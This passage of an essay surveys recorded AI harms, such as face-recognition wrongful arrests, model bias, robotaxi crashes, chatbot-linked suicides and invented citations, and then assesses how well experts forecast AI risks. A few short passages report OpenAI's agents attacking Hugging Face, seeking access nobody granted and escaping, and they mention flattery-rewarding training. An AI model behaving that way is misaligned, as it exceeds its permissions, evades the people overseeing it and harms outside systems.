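These differences did not show in the three systems' overall accuracy, which ranged from 88 to 94 per cent. To check whether poor photographs from some of the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were good and skin types varied most. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

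The companies responded quickly. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker women had fallen to about 2 per cent for Microsoft, 4 per cent for Face++ and 17 per cent for IBM. Microsoft later withdrew the feature. Audits rarely lead directly to repairs, and this one probably did because the fault was easy to measure and embarrassing to leave unfixed.

Buolamwini and Gebru studied software that guesses people's sex, which is a different task from identifying them. But they also wrote that police might wrongly accuse someone of a crime after software confidently misidentified a person in security footage. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft based on a false match to a blurred surveillance picture.

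### From false match to arrest

Face recognition has since become much more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reviews tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. The error rate for matching two good photographs fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. But among the ten best systems, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. These ratios are uncertain because NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and cameras and labelling errors also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one leading company put the difference between racial groups at about 1.5 times in practice.

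British police use of facial recognition is a clear example of why such gaps persist. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test said that the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person's picture was in the collection. It also said that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but gave no figures for those groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reported false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, rising to 9.9 per cent for black women.

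Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024 and had ordered an increase in the similarity score that two faces need for the software to return a possible match. This reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, revealed that forces complained and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many innocent people they had questioned.

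The American Civil Liberties Union knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). One was Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman accused of trying to lure a child in a town more than 300 miles from his home. A restaurant worker picked Dillon's picture out of a line-up, but this was not independent confirmation. Software that makes a false match usually picks someone who resembles the suspect, so Dillon probably looked more like the suspect than the others in the line-up did. Police also had reasons to doubt the match. An employee had called the suspect a "regular", and licence-plate readers had no record of Dillon's car near the restaurant.

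In another case, US marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother in July 2025 over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported that she spent about six months in jail.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore predicted the harm correctly but described only part of its cause. Most of the known victims are black, which fits their concern about unequal errors, but police also repeatedly skipped ordinary checks. Written rules did not always prevent this. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a rule that matches were only leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom one of its detectives had arrested over a bad cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion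 by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

### Bias in language models

Bias also appeared in language models, but it was harder to summarise. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-room cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental-health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

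Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models on hiring decisions the same year. Once they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent. This is the opposite of what most people expected in 2018. The general warning that models treat groups differently still holds, but auditors have to measure the direction of the bias for each model and task.

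### Driverless cars and trolley problems

Some of the best-known research on driverless cars in these years concerned versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from philosophy about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Cars have hardly ever faced that choice. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in *Nature* in 2018, collected almost 40 million answers about whom a car with failed brakes should spare. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age or sex.

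The Uber crash of March 2018 involved no such choice. Besides the disabled emergency brake, investigators found a flaw in how the software tracked Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Researchers who study the dilemmas reply that cars constantly make milder choices of this kind, such as how much room to leave a cyclist and how much to leave a lorry. That is a fair reason to study the subject, but it does not justify the attention given to dilemmas in which the brakes fail.

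In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

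The record of Waymo, Google's sister company, is much better. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of the data because American regulators require it to report crashes. The distance was too short to tell much about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so over the same distance they would be involved in 0.7 deaths on average, and in none about half the time.

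Waymo's failures have been of a different kind. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after a software update meant to prevent it. That December a power cut in San Francisco left many of the cars stranded at dark traffic lights. Every car in a fleet runs the same software and can repeat the same mistake, so one fault can endanger more people than a bad human driver does.

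Partial automation has probably done more harm than driverless taxis. In 2024 federal investigators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers who had relied too heavily on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 rated the safety of autonomous vehicles second among 13 issues. That rating looks too high so far for driverless taxis, but it is easier to defend if the category includes cars that still need an attentive driver.

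### People who confide in chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities. His mother sued, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

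In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million vulnerable people a week whom a badly designed reply could reach. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many such users.

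The evidence on dependence is also mixed. In a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Training that rewards flattery could make chatbots harder to stop using and less likely to challenge a dangerous idea.

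A few experts had foreseen parts of this. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. The psychologist Sherry Turkle warned for years about machines that imitate companionship. British principles for robotics from 2010 included a rule that robots should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them.

The closest warning came from a 2016 audit in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in which Adam Miner and colleagues told four phone assistants, including Apple's Siri, about suicidal thoughts, depression and abuse. Some assistants gave a helpline number in reply to "I want to commit suicide", but none did for "I am depressed". Miner and colleagues were right that people would bring such problems to a machine, but they worried that the machine would fail to understand. The later lawsuits concern chatbots that kept a fluent conversation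 going for months.

### Invented facts

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts, a fault usually called hallucination. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks such cases worldwide, had found more than 500 by November 2025. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that Whisper, an OpenAI speech-transcription system used in some hospital software, inserted invented phrases into about 1 per cent of recordings.

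Engineers knew of the fault before 2020. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles warned that translation software could produce fluent sentences unrelated to the original, and in 2018 Anna Rohrbach and colleagues measured how often captioning programs described objects that were not in the picture. But both papers were about improving translation or captions, so courts were outside their scope.

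Timothy Bickmore and colleagues came closer to predicting the consequences. In 2018 they had 54 volunteers put medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant and say what they would do next. When the volunteers reached an answer, 29 per cent of their intended actions could have caused harm and 16 per cent could have caused death. The assistants mostly misrecognised questions or gave incomplete answers. Today's systems fail differently, but trusting an answer because it sounds confident carries the same danger.

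### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, is the obvious source for a ranking of harms. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event into a numbered incident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the total at over 1,000 cases, and AI Index counted 233 new ones for 2024. Entry 896 dates from January 2025 and entry 1305 from that December, so the editors seem to have added about 400 during the year. A similar service from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, searches the news automatically.

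An incident is a poor unit for comparing harms. The AI Incident Database counts Incident 896 and Incident 1305 as one incident each. Incident 896 groups the wrongful arrests of seven named people by American police, in different cities and years, because a single article described them all. Incident 1305 covers biased searches by every British police force and names no victim.

Press coverage also affects which incidents are recorded. A wrongful arrest makes a good story once the victim learns that facial recognition was involved, but someone rejected for a job by a biased model rarely finds out. News reports can also get basic facts wrong. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) names the man as Richard Dillon and dates his arrest to 2023, while the ACLU, which represents him, names him as Robert Dillon and dates it to August 2024. Counts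 of known wrongful arrests also vary by source. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine in March 2026, and the ACLU reported 15 three months later.

Counts by type of harm therefore come from sources that measure very different things.

| Harm | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after face matches | 15 by June 2026 | People publicly known in the United States |
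| Invented material in court cases | Over 500 by November 2025 | Cases that one researcher had found |
| Fatal crashes linked to overreliance on Autopilot | At least 13 by 2024 | Crashes that federal investigators examined |
| Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations | About 1.2 million users a week in October 2025 | OpenAI's own estimate, whatever the cause |

The table has over thirty times as many cases of invented citations as wrongful arrests, but these counts don't measure how serious the cases are. A judge usually catches a false citation before deciding a case, while Christopher Gatlin, one of the people arrested after a false match, spent 17 months in jail.

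### A panel's priorities in 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, approached the question differently. It sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups but did not rank them:

- misuse, including fraud and other crime with generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
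- malfunctions, meaning unreliable systems and loss of control;
- wider effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including reliance on AI companions.

In 2019, bias in criminal justice had the highest rating in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and fairness appeared in most ethics guidelines. The 2026 report has no separate section on bias, although the 2025 edition did. Between the two editions, the panel narrowed its scope to emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, which excludes COMPAS, police face searches and driverless taxis. The omission is therefore not evidence that bias has become less harmful.

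| Judgment | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores err differently by race (2016) | Yes | Partly, since different arrest rates explain much of the gap | Already present | Still open |
| Face software will lead to false accusations (2018) | Yes | Partly, since police also skipped checks | No date given | Still open, since many cases may be hidden |
| Driverless cars are among the top issues to manage (2019) | Yes | None named | Within the ten years given | Too high so far for driverless taxis |

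Incident counts and the panel's list also have opposite gaps. A database can only contain incidents that have already happened, and Grey and Segerie cite its cases as examples of individual and local harm, the mildest level on their scale. The panel's list includes biological weapons because of tests and expert reasoning, without any recorded attack. Someone who ranked risks by recorded incidents alone would put these weapons last and would have to revise the ranking after the first successful attack.

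## Studies of forecasters' track records

Several researchers have scored collections of AI forecasts. They found a good deal of overconfidence, and in recent years most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Nearly all the forecasts were about what AI would be able to do or how much money it would earn. Very few were about which risks mattered most, so these studies are weak evidence about which experts to trust on that question.

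### What reviewers knew by 2016

By 2014 there was already good evidence that experts could not predict when human-level AI would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed 95 predictions of its arrival date, made between 1950 and 2012, and found them little better than guesses. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

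Experts do best on problems that recur and give quick feedback, but someone predicting a machine that nobody has built gets almost no feedback. Armstrong and colleagues added that people can often schedule progress that takes only hard work, but not progress that depends on a new idea. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved in 2014, as an example of a problem that might need new ideas.

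They also found that credentials could mislead. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Their plan was careful, but the work took many decades longer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly explained why ambiguous language and context would defeat the programs of the time, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limits.

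Muehlhauser wrote his 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He had expected Dreyfus's critique to be poor, but after reading the original, he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

Muehlhauser mainly asked whether past hype meant that current forecasts were also too optimistic. He found that the worst hype about human-level AI ran from 1956 to about 1973, and that opinion was divided even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Events have refuted only the first two answers. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and AI researchers themselves coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against inflated expectations.

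The history therefore gave little support to a rule that AI experts always expect too much. Applying that rule to forecasts of language or mathematics after 2016 would have made them less accurate.

### Kurzweil and Brooks

Grades also depend heavily on who awards them. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements, gave the list to nine volunteers in random order, and counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". In the remaining cases, the volunteers could not classify the statement. One review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, and another gave him 127 out of 147.

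Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They attributed the success to Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends in computing, and advised readers to trust the trends more than his judgment.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050 and has publicly scored them for eight years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had "held up pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic.

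Most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Of the 18 about cars, 17 give only an earliest date or rule the event out before 2050. Someone who expected no progress at all would have scored the same on those 17 so far. The predictions were still useful in 2018, when companies were promising driverless cars within a few years. But this format penalizes a forecaster only when something happens before the stated date, so a forecaster whose dates are far too early still gets full marks.

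Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, but admits that in 2018 he had no idea what it would be. Someone preparing for AI risks needed to know what it would be, because problems such as prompt injection and flattering chatbots are specific to language models.

In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, closed seven more predictions before their dates and left 19 open. One of the open predictions is that no driverless taxi service in a major American city will take passengers between places of their choosing before 2032. Waymo appears to do this already, but Brooks does not count it because people can intervene remotely when a car gets stuck. He relaxed that rule and counted Waymo for another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 cities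 before 2028. An outside grader would have applied the same rule to both and might have marked the 2032 prediction wrong.

One of Brooks's predictions does concern a risk. He expected that no car would apply a solution to the trolley problem in an accident before 2050. None is known to have done so, which supports his view that the dilemma deserved less attention than it got.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

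In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

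By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
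| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying these ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but that is a fair measure only if the questions were independent. One better training method can raise all four scores at once, so the evidence is closer to that of a single question, which favours the experts by a factor of about three.

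The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may simply have expected fast change in whatever they studied, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public.

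However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears to take seriously. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and the two groups still disagreed after months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether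 Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. Todd compared forecasts from 2025, including his own, with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress even more than AI experts had. Someone who assumed that anything company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

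| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI agents finish 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

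Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

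He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who treats the first step as a gain of two points will expect a system at 10 per cent to reach 12 instead of 20.

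The error looks smaller in other assessments. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in a survey about progress in 2025 was 40 per cent for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and the best score was 82 per cent. These forecasts were easier to get right than most of Todd's because they covered a shorter period.

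Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace it described, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

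None of these numbers measures a risk. Knowing in 2025 that AI would score 94 per cent on FrontierMath would not have shown whether fraud, prompt injection or agents escaping from tests would do the most harm. The closest thing to a scored forecast of a safety problem comes from a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021. Its forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist adversarial examples. It would have been wrong to assume that safety would improve as fast as ability, though one test is weak evidence.

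### Reviews of the early safety community

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some people revisited the early AI safety community's writings. Muehlhauser asked Anthropic's Claude models how accurate four pre-2015 texts looked and which of their claims were most clearly false. He then had the models check their own findings, but published the assessments without vetting them himself.

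In Muehlhauser's summary of the verdicts, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were both mostly right about the kind of problem AI would pose but mostly wrong about the kind of technology that would pose it. The models found that some of the drives Steve Omohundro predicted had appeared, but in systems unlike those he had imagined. In assessing a recorded 2013 conversation among five people, the models described Yudkowsky as both "the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room".

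These verdicts are plausible, but they are weak evidence. Muehlhauser, who took part in the 2013 conversation, chose the texts after an event that seemed to vindicate them. The models had information about who wrote each text and what had happened since. Dario Amodei, whose company makes the models, also took part in the conversation.

Armstrong and colleagues examined Omohundro's argument in 2014, before any event could influence them. They separated the claim that a capable system *could* develop the drives he described, which they thought nearly certain, from the claim that it very probably *would*, which needed further assumptions. They pointed out that people are intelligent, yet many turn down power or don't try to improve themselves. This distinction has held up well. The agents in July sought access that nobody had told them to seek, but OpenAI traced part of that behaviour to its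 own training.

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He wrote that speculation about AI was distracting them from global poverty and animal welfare. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called that judgment a serious mistake. He had assumed that if the concern were sound, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be acting on it. He had also distrusted any argument that relied on imagining technology that did not exist.

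Matthews now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned Muehlhauser's 2016 study. He discloses his employment, but it gives him a reason to think well of the people his employer has long supported. The people he remembers meeting in 2015 are also unrepresentative, since they include a co-founder of Anthropic and the founder of a leading safety organisation. He would find it harder to recall anyone there who made a bad prediction and left the field.

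Matthews claims less than his title suggests. He says that these people were right to expect AI to become hugely important, and that they disagreed among themselves about how dangerous it was. His examples of good recent forecasts concern investment and the general state of AI. They justify listening to the community's warnings, but they do not show that the community ranked the dangers correctly.

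### The sceptics' record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and people must then change how they work. They reject the idea that AI is about to become a superintelligent agent, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

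Their view has held up better over the past year than the benchmark results might suggest. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The solved mathematics problems do not refute the essay, which treats inventing a method and getting people to use it as separate steps that happen at different speeds. The escape of OpenAI's agents is harder to reconcile with the claim about control, although the company shut the research model down within days.

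Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that false alarms do harm. They think that if governments severely restrict AI because of fears about superintelligence, and AI turns out to be a normal technology, the restrictions will make its ordinary harms worse, including inequality.

The political scientist John Mueller has spent much of his career studying warnings that did not come true, for example in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). In 1963 John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. By the end of the 1970s, no more than eight countries had nuclear weapons. Mueller argues that most governments found them expensive and not very useful, while others credit the 1968 treaty against their spread and American promises to defend allies.

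Mueller's examples are a good reason to start from a low probability when someone predicts a new kind of disaster. They can't show how low it should be, because he chose alarms that proved false. To find how often such warnings come true, someone would have to list all the serious warnings from a given period, including those that came true.

### What a fair test would need

Nobody seems to have properly tested the risk priorities that experts set between 2015 and 2019. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even forecasters of general AI lack a body of predictions with known outcomes to learn from. Language models largely drafted that review, under human direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues wanted the institutions that check forecasts to be independent of the companies whose future is being forecast. Anyone who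 grades warnings about those companies' products should also be independent of them.

The organisers would have to finalise the list of statements before anyone looked at outcomes. They could include every risk named in a set of reports and surveys, even the dull ones, and record the date and any ranking for each. They would also have to separate what experts expected to happen from what they wanted people to work on.

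The graders should not know who wrote each statement, because a famous name affects how convincing the statement looks. Someone would have to paraphrase the statements first, since a phrase like "overpopulation on Mars" gives the author away. If a grader recognises a statement anyway, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber and checking whether the verdict changes.

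Each statement also needs several graders. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, people could not agree whether AI had matched human translators or won at StarCraft, and one had settled the translation question with a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Organisers can measure how far graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)

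If two graders each answer "yes" to 60 per cent of the statements, they would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. That is too low to show which of two experts with similar scores was more accurate.

Finally, the experts' rankings need a simple baseline, because a high score is weak evidence of foresight if a simple rule does almost as well. One candidate is the rule "today's harms continue", which ranks risks by the damage they were already doing in the year of the statement. For example, five risks make ten pairs. If an expert puts eight pairs in the right order and the rule gets seven, the expert has beaten the rule by only one pair.

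The no-change rule has an unfair advantage with rare disasters, because a decade will usually pass without one even if the danger is real. This is partly why it did well in the 2022 tournament. A fair test would separately score forecasts of steps towards a catastrophe, such as an AI agent escaping from a test, provided the organisers had named those steps in advance.

AI could make future tests much cheaper. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. It is less clear how well they handle the conditional questions that priorities depend on, such as how much a given safety measure would reduce a given harm. An AI grader has the same problem with old statements as a human one, because its training data covers what happened afterwards. A model trained only on text from before 2020 could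 at least estimate what a reader of the time would have expected.
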